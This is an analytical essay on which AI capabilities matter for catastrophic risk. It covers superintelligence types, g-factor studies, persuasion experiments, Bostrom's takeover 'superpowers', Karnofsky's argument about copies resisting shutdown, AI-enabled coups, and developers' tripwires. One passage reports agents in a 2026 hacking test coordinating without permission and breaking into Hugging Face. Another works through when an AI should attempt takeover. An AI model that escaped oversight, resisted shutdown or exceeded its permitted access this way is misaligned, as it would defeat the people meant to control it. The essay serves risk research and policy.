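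If a proof would take one mathematician ten years, a copy of that mathematician running 100 times faster would finish it in about five weeks. A hundred mathematicians at normal speed would match that only if they could divide the proof into a hundred equal parts and work on all of them at once. If each step depends on the one before, they might hardly save any time. And if the proof needs an idea that no human mind could hold, neither extra speed nor extra people would produce it. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the others, so their long-run reach is the same even though they suit different tasks at first.

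The case for worrying about many copies of a human-level AI is mostly about their number. It depends on cheap computing and on work that can be divided among the copies, but not on the copies being smarter than people. People have some experience with large groups of capable strangers, such as foreign armies and rival companies, and an expert could in principle check any single piece of the copies' work. The main difficulty is that there might be far too much of it to check.

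AI that reasons better than humans would pose a different problem, because people might be unable to judge its plans even with unlimited time, just as a beginner at chess cannot tell whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is a blunder. They also couldn't predict which technologies it would find. But this case depends on two further claims, that much better reasoning is possible and that it would achieve much more than a large amount of human-level reasoning.

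Definitions of advanced AI often combine the forms. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI described superintelligence as AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) sets a lower threshold for "powerful AI", which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and most of the AI's advantage over humanity would come from speed and numbers. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition for the level at which AI raises concerns for civilisation as a whole, so he thinks the danger starts well before Bourgon's level.

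How much this matters in practice depends on how long AI stays near the human level. MIRI expects AI to pass through that level quickly. It cites Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Progress was much slower in chess, where programs were beating amateurs in tournaments by the late 1960s but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Unlike most scientific work, both games also have perfect rules for scoring and let a program play millions of practice games.

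A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Problem* objected that the argument leaves out the period of roughly human-level AI. The commenter might agree that two years of it would not be enough to solve the safety problem, but thought the argument was invalid without showing why. Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that there is no ceiling at the human level, but doubts that there is a slippery slope from human-level AI to superintelligence. These objections to MIRI's forecast are fair, but they are weaker against the criterion, because a capability can be the most important one even if it arrives with a few years' notice.

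### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

MIRI's first premise is that humans are dominant because of the way they think. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that human brilliance comes mostly from "collective brains", communities that share and improve information over many generations, rather than from the raw processing power of individuals. On their account, the human line gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years mainly because a bigger brain could learn more from other people, rather than because it could solve more problems alone.

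According to the theory, people invent more when they belong to a larger, better-connected and more varied population. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which more populous counties produced more innovations per person, especially if their residents came from varied backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. This comparison helps separate the effect of place from that of family background, but inventive people may have moved to diverse counties. The researchers partly addressed this problem by using chance influences on where immigrants settled, such as the routes of new railways.

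Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, gives a simpler reason to take culture seriously. Ten thousand years ago, the height of chimpanzee culture was using twigs to extract termites, and it still is. In the same period, humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Human brains changed little, so a rise in individual intelligence cannot explain most of this progress. But chimpanzees raised among people do not learn engineering, so something about the human brain must also make such learning possible.

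If a small change in the brain mattered because it let knowledge accumulate, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence for MIRI's argument that another increase in brainpower would have a similar effect. A LessWrong post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, describes the gap as a threshold. Animals on the human side of it win against those on the other, but this doesn't mean the smarter animal always wins. The post leaves open whether AI would cross a further threshold that people cannot.

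The culture objection gives much less reason to doubt that AI will have large effects. AI systems already learn from more text than any person could read, and a company can copy everything one system has learned to a million others. So if shared knowledge made humans powerful, AI has an advantage there. The objection mainly shifts the emphasis from better individual minds to larger networks of minds.

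Henrich and Muthukrishna say that too much connection between people can slow innovation, because everybody may settle on an early solution that later proves inferior. Electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, but almost disappeared after Henry Ford's cheap Model T arrived in 1908. A million copies of one AI model would probably favour the same ideas and miss the same errors, like a huge population with little variety. Adding a differently trained model might help more than adding another million copies. Evaluators who accept this theory should test how well groups of AI systems build on one another's results over months, as well as how well one system answers hard questions.

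### Whether intelligence is one quantity

MIRI says that intelligence presumably consists of several faculties and the interactions between them, and does not need it to be a single substance in the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, had already described intelligence in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) as a complex system of specialised, interdependent processes. According to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers showed that the argument could hold even if "intelligence" is a grab-bag of different abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones.

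Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to physical strength. Arms and legs have different muscles, but people with strong arms usually have strong legs, because age, hormones and training affect both. "Strength" is therefore a useful word even though no single thing in the body is strength.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in AI models. They try to find one number per model that best predicts its results across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

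*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used far more models, put that share at 75%, and a study by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites put it at about 66%. But the number of factors varies with the method and the tests. The earliest such analysis, by Burnell and colleagues, covered only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that they found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

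| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| People taking mental tests | Many populations | Many test batteries | Typically 40–60% |

These figures could reflect companies improving many separate skills at once, rather than general intelligence in machines. If a company has one team working on arithmetic and another on translation, and both improve their part of the model every year, the two scores will rise together even if the skills have nothing in common. Krakauer tried to allow for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, which lowered the figure from 90% to 77%. That doesn't remove the effect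 of spending, since models released in the same month differ greatly in how much computing and data went into them.

The common factor may also measure knowledge more than reasoning. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their results showed general "achievement", which is close to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

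The factor may have weakened. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, but acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards.

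A common factor in AI models' scores would not show that AI is equally good at everything. If three models scored 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in managing projects, one factor would explain all of the variation between the models, because their scores in the two subjects rise together. Yet every model would be far better at mathematics than at managing projects.

Real systems in 2026 have a somewhat similar profile. They can prove new theorems and search gene databases for most of a day, but OpenAI's agents still often need human help with research tasks that take a few hours. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but not at open-ended research.

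Some of the difficulty with long tasks may come from small errors that add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes a hundred steps without error in only 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore suddenly remove much of the unevenness. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied look harder to fix this way, because the agents failed at judging what would count as a sound answer.

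MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", so an uneven profile does not refute its view. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a bizarre mistake does not prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not prove that it has broad abilities. This is sensible, but it makes MIRI's criterion hard to use. If performance on particular tasks can't settle whether a system has become general, evaluators need some other sign.

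*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends asking how much a system learns instead of how much it knows. A newcomer who memorises the route to each shop may drive those routes faster than a neighbour who studies a map, but only the neighbour can cope with a closed road. The supplement acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and it treats generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, could play only chess, while a variant of the methods behind AlphaGo mastered both chess and Go.

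The method used to train an AI model may be more general than the model itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can also use it to learn string theory. If human or AI researchers found an algorithm that learned from as few examples as people do, it would probably work in many fields.

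Even a very general algorithm needs data to learn from. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data will definitely slow progress, because AI research includes skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments and coordinating many lines of research. Forethought agrees that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion but doubts that it will prevent one. The dispute would be easier to judge if companies published how much practice their models need to learn an unfamiliar job and how well the models do it afterwards.

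### What more intelligence buys

Amodei uses an idea from economics to consider how much intelligence beyond the human level would achieve. If an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves nothing, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. He suggests estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon, and he lists five things that can limit the return.

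| Limit | Example | What might loosen it later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without results from particle accelerators | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable far ahead | Very little |
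| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial rules, or science that needs fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

A drug trial shows how several of these interact. Suppose half of patients with a certain cancer die within a year on existing treatment, and a new drug would reduce this to 45%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If hospitals enrol 100 patients a month, enrolment takes about 31 months. The researchers then follow the last patients for a year, so the whole trial takes about 43 months.

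Now suppose that a more intelligent designer finds a drug that reduces deaths to 10%. About 17 patients in each group would be enough to detect such a large difference, though regulators would want more to look for rare side effects. With 17 per group, enrolment takes about ten days and the whole trial just over a year. The better drug makes the trial about 3.5 times faster without any change to the rules. An even more intelligent designer could save only the ten days of enrolment, because the year of waiting would remain until someone found an earlier sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicted survival.

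Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough. He expects good drugs to take about a year each from start to finish, with many in development at once and only a few rounds of trial and error. He therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

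The forecast also assumes that intelligence is scarce in biology today. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a method of editing genes, which suggests that they overlooked a connection. But such connections look easier in hindsight, and some of the delay may have come from waiting for other tools.

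MIRI thinks experiments will limit a smarter mind much less than this. In 2015, it replied that researchers can speed up many physical experiments, and that a team thinking a thousand times faster would quickly invent tools to help. In the 2025 supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that a fast thinker must sometimes wait, but lists ways to wait less. The thinker could get more out of old data, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, run many quick and unreliable tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers do something similar now. They fix software by trial and error because mistakes do little harm, but they can't do that with a space probe, so they plan it with great care.

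The supplement's historical examples give mixed support. Researchers expected the Human Genome Project to take 15 years. They found and removed a bottleneck, and better methods let them map most of the genome in the final two years, but the project still took 13 years. Einstein completed his theory of general relativity in 1915, and it first passed a test on new data during an eclipse in 1919. According to the supplement, careful thinkers already knew the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein had precise measurements to work with, while the particle physicists in Amodei's example have many theories and no data to choose between them. Better reasoning would not supply that data. Drug research is usually closer to the physicists' situation, since nobody has measured most of what a new molecule does in the human body.

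Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how long intelligence takes to get around obstacles, and less about whether it can. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around all of them except physical laws. In a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks lack quick workarounds. That is true, but it is equally hard to be confident that quick workarounds exist before anyone has found them.

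The answer may also differ for benefits and harms. Amodei's list includes laws and the duty not to hurt people, which would restrain an AI system only if it respected them. A system that ignored them could skip trials and permissions, but it would have fewer chances to learn from failure, because one failed attempt might alert people in time to stop the next.

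## Capabilities that give power over others

People's ability to stop a superhuman system after one failed attempt would depend on how much power it had already gained. Some researchers therefore judge a capability by how much control it would give an AI system, or whoever directs it, over everyone else. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

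A capability gives less power over others when they have it too. A better way of breaking into computers is much less useful to an attacker once every target can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses, whereas a new medicine helps a patient just as much if her neighbours also have it. Better technology is also rarely enough by itself. The few hundred Spaniards who led the conquest of the Aztec empire had superior weapons, but they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the population.

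### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of the book's reading-group guide, summarises their uses.

| Superpower | What an AI system could use it for | What else it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Any skill it lacks |
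| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents | Better use of its other skills |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, escaping human control | Money, access to computers, help from AI researchers |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control | Computing power for research |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Income from inventions |
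| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Hired experts, computing power |

Intelligence amplification leads most directly to the other capabilities, since a system that excelled at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. Other routes are slower. A system skilled at hacking could steal money to hire researchers, and one skilled at manipulation could persuade researchers to help. Strategizing is the hardest to turn into other capabilities, because a plan achieves nothing until someone or something carries it out.

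Some of these conversions depend on other people's cooperation. In the discussion below the guide, one reader worried about an AI system that traded shares so well that it made trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets, or make traders sign on paper in person, rather than let one actor own so much. Wealth gives power only while other people recognise the owner's claim to it, so a fortune would be much more dangerous if its owner turned it into factories or weapons before anyone reacted.

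In Bostrom's definition, an AI system has a superpower only if its skill at some task substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system could beat every human hacker and still lack a hacking superpower, if the world's security staff and their own AI tools repaired weaknesses as fast as it found them. It could also lose a superpower if its rivals caught up. Evaluators who test one system in isolation therefore cannot tell whether it has a superpower.

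AI research automation matters under this criterion because it could turn a lead of a few months into a large advantage. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a company three months ahead of its rival has software about 1.6 times as efficient. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed three months behind, the leader's software would be about 100 times as efficient. The rival might close the gap by stealing the leader's methods, or partly make up for it with more chips. A company far ahead of one rival may still be much weaker than the rest of the world combined.

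The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book the guide quotes, doubts that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. He argues that brains grew far more before humans appeared than during the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable rise in power. Bostrom thinks the gap between a supercomputer and a person would be like the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. This is a good objection to inferring power from intelligence in general, but it is weaker for particular skills such as hacking and weapons research, which already give people power in well-understood ways.

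### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers can test social manipulation by measuring how far a conversation changes someone's opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

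| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was four points below the AI average.

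AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, its factual claims also fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The restriction changed speed, length and content at once, so the result doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But it suggests that AI's advantage came from supplying more material rather than from understanding people better.

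The material did not have to be accurate. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. This is worrying for anyone who hopes audiences will filter out bad arguments themselves.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. AI increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much.

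When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the first donation decision, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new one.

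These results fall well short of showing power over a society. The participants were paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, and few voters would do that for a campaign. If 5% of an electorate did, and reacted as the participants did, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points immediately, with 0.1 points remaining after ten months. That might decide a close vote, but a larger lasting change would probably require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether their effects add up. Bostrom's scenario also requires an AI system to win over particular people with much to lose, such as an engineer who controls its servers, and a donation of a few pence is weak evidence that it could.

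If rival campaigns used equally good AI, much of its effect might cancel out. But even with equal access, the company supplying the AI would have an advantage over both campaigns, because it could decide which positions its models would argue for.

### Planning, awareness and unstoppable effects

Bostrom's standard is demanding, since a system must outdo the rest of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks for less skill but adds two conditions about how the system thinks:

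- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that the model is accurate enough to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown, and it would use the answer in its plans.

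AlphaGo plans its moves but has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan does not count as a planner unless it chooses its words to advance an objective.

The extra conditions matter because power is useful for almost any objective. A system that met all three would often have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to take it away. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup. Carlsmith thinks people would probably contain the damage from a system that did not seek power, because it could do harm only with the power it already had. In 2021, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for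 danger, and he set his own low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. The definition depends only on the technology's effects and doesn't require plans, objectives or high intelligence, so it could still apply if future AI worked quite differently from today's.

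Because the definition of prepotence assumes that everyone agrees to stop the technology, it excludes harms that continue only because people fail to cooperate. If competition kept companies automating jobs but a worldwide agreement could still end the process, the technology would not be prepotent, however unlikely that agreement was. Prepotence is also hard to use as a warning sign because it describes an outcome to avoid rather than an ability people can test for before deployment.

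### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. For example, if training took 10^30 operations and each copy used 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of computation could run about 320 million copies for a year.

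His own estimate is several hundred million copies, based on a forecast of the cost of human-level AI around 2036. That would be more than 100 times the membership of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies could then grow as they earned money and improved their own software. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could match 20 million researchers, which is much lower but still far more people than any company employs.

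Karnofsky expects such a large population of copies to find a way to keep people from switching off the computers they run on. The copies might pay people to rent servers for them, trick people into doing so, or make it look as if they were doing ordinary work for the company that ran them. He also doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would preserve a balance of power, because the AI systems might side with one another against people. He asks only whether they could win, and deliberately leaves aside why they would turn against people.

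Much of the argument therefore depends on coordination. If half of the copies stayed loyal to their users, they could help find and stop the others. Hundreds of millions of copies working remotely would also need people to maintain power stations and replace broken equipment, at least until robots could do it. The numbers show that a hostile population of AI systems could be a serious threat, but they are much weaker evidence that it would win.

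In July 2026, AI agents did coordinate without permission, on a far smaller scale. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

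METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. That is very different from seeking power over people, and a break-in is less surprising in a hacking test than in office work. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents once it knew. But hundreds of them worked together despite measures meant to prevent it, which makes Karnofsky's assumption more plausible. The harder part of his argument, that AI systems could keep operating while people tried to shut them down, remains untested.

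The same system can meet some of these standards but not others. Suppose a company runs 100 million copies of a model in three data centres. Each copy makes its own plans, understands its situation and does any remote job as well as a competent professional, but not as well as the best.

| Standard | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Probably not | The rest of the world, with its own AI tools, can do more |
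| Carlsmith's three properties | Only if the copies count as one system | No copy beats the best humans, but a large team of copies might |
| Prepotence | Not yet | People could still cut off the power to three sites |
| Karnofsky's numbers | Yes, if the copies coordinated | They would outnumber any army and might secure other servers first |

If the copies secured servers that nobody could reach, the system might become prepotent overnight without learning anything new, and a test of its skills would not detect the change.

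### How defences change the threshold

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, suggests looking for "crucial capabilities", skills that would make an AI system dangerous even if it were unimpressive at everything else. He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Developers now set test thresholds for the last two. In the published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he argues that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

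How much skill an attacker needs depends on the world's defences. If power companies fixed software weaknesses within a day of learning about them instead of within a month, an attacker would need much more skill to do the same damage. The skill needed could also fall without any progress in AI, for example if a country connected more of its infrastructure to the internet. Sometimes no unusual ability is needed, since a person with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

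Sotala thinks an AI system could warrant concern even without a decisive strategic advantage. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk, which could mean ten million or more deaths. An AI system with only this lesser advantage might cause such a catastrophe even if it failed to take over the world.

A rational AI system might act before it was sure to win, because waiting is risky if other AI systems are preparing too. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will act first and end its opportunity. If it waits, its overall chance is 20% of 40%, or 8%, so it would do better to act now. Such an early attempt would probably fail and warn people about the danger, but it could do great damage first.

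### Power in human hands

An AI system could also contribute to a catastrophe without any plans of its own, because people could supply the plans. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no objectives or understanding of politics. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, chose the target and spent years preparing the attack. A government or criminal group could likewise use a far more capable system to break into networks or design weapons, while people decided what to attack and when to hide.

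Carlsmith worries less about AI that doesn't seek power because it would not resist being shut down. That reason is weaker when people use such AI to gain power over others, since they might resist the shutdown themselves. Relying on human direction somewhat limits this danger, because one person can supervise only so many systems and conspirators leave messages and payments that investigators can find. Even so, it could arrive earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it requires advanced capability but not agentic planning or strategic awareness.

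In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and co-authors argue that AI could let a very small group, perhaps a single person, take over a country. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that rulers would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but they describe people seizing power deliberately. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later deploys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it against everyone else.

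*AI-enabled coups* singles out capabilities including weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, all of which resemble items on Bostrom's list. But a coup that relied on loyal machines might need much less capable AI. A robot guard that fights no better than a soldier is still useful to a dictator if it will fire on a crowd when the soldier would refuse. The best warning signs for this route would be how much of the army, police and civil service could function without human consent, and who could change the instructions of the AI systems involved. Exclusive access, by contrast, helps a small group only if their AI is much better than everyone else's. This route would become far more dangerous if automated research widened that lead.

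No country has yet automated most of its security forces, so the argument relies on the history of coups carried out by people and on forecasts about AI. Governments could prevent some of these scenarios by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and letting several independent groups inspect it. Secret loyalties would be harder to stop, since inspectors might have to find behaviour that appears only when a particular person gives a specific command.

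A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted AI-enabled coup would make a takeover by AI itself much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and they could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control.

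## Capabilities that could cause a catastrophe: the tests that developers and regulators use

AI might help to cause catastrophes other than a takeover by people or by AI, and developers and regulators mostly use a criterion that covers these too. They track a capability if it could lead to severe harm by a route that somebody can describe in advance, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon.

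If-then commitments let companies decide what to do before a dangerous capability arrives. A company promises that if a model gains a certain capability, specific safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. The capability that triggers the promise is called a tripwire. Companies plan ahead because difficult safeguards take too long to build once a model is already dangerous. They don't build every safeguard now because that would slow useful work to prevent harms that no current model could cause.

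### Choosing tripwires

By late 2024, several AI companies had published tripwires, with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the reasoning. He wanted each tripwire to have:

- A plausible threat model, in which wide use of AI with the capability would add to the risks that society already faces.
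- Safeguards that could be hard to build. If a quick, cheap fix is enough, a company can simply apply it.
- Very high potential damage without those safeguards. He looked for a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, a "substantial" chance of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
- A description precise enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
- A chance of emerging fairly soon.

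Karnofsky does not give figures for the two chances. If "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, the expected loss would be $1 billion in each case. A safeguard that halved the risk would then be worth adopting if it cost less than $500 million, counting the value of any useful work it delayed. In principle he wants every tripwire to pass a calculation like this, but he accepts that the likelihoods will always depend heavily on judgment.

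The damage test excludes many harmful capabilities. For example, AI that was very good at fraud would cause losses, but banks would respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection, some of it using the same kind of AI. They might contain the fraud before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky was left with six tripwires.

| Capability | How it could lead to catastrophe | A demanding test |
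|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could make weapons that now require an expert | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without AI |
| Raising a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of top experts | More countries could secretly develop advanced weapons | People with some expertise attempt safe versions of tasks that normally need top experts |
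| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Whoever had the AI could sway elections | Experts try to use AI to beat the lowest known cost per changed vote |
| Raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Large attacks on power and water, theft of AI models | Mid-level professionals use AI to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Attackers could outpace the people who repair software | Specialists measure how much AI raises their rate of discovery |
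| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Other dangers could arrive before anyone was ready | AI does real research tasks, while developers watch for faster progress |

The support for these six varies. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a biological attack could plausibly do the same. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for hacking than for some of the other dangers. He found no good way to estimate the dollar cost of a manipulated election. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

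He uses "limit evals" to mean the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. Most tests are much easier, and an easy test is informative mainly when a model fails it. A model that cannot answer written questions about a weapon probably cannot guide a novice through making one, but a model that answers them all might still be no help when an experiment goes wrong. Once a model passes the easy tests, a company has to run harder ones or assume that the model may be dangerous.

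### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar purpose. The company closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
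- Net new: without advanced AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) would not allow the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people suffer the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas pass all five tests. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold, where a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, where it could create a new kind of danger.

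| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological weapon without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
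| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong security during development. If it reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

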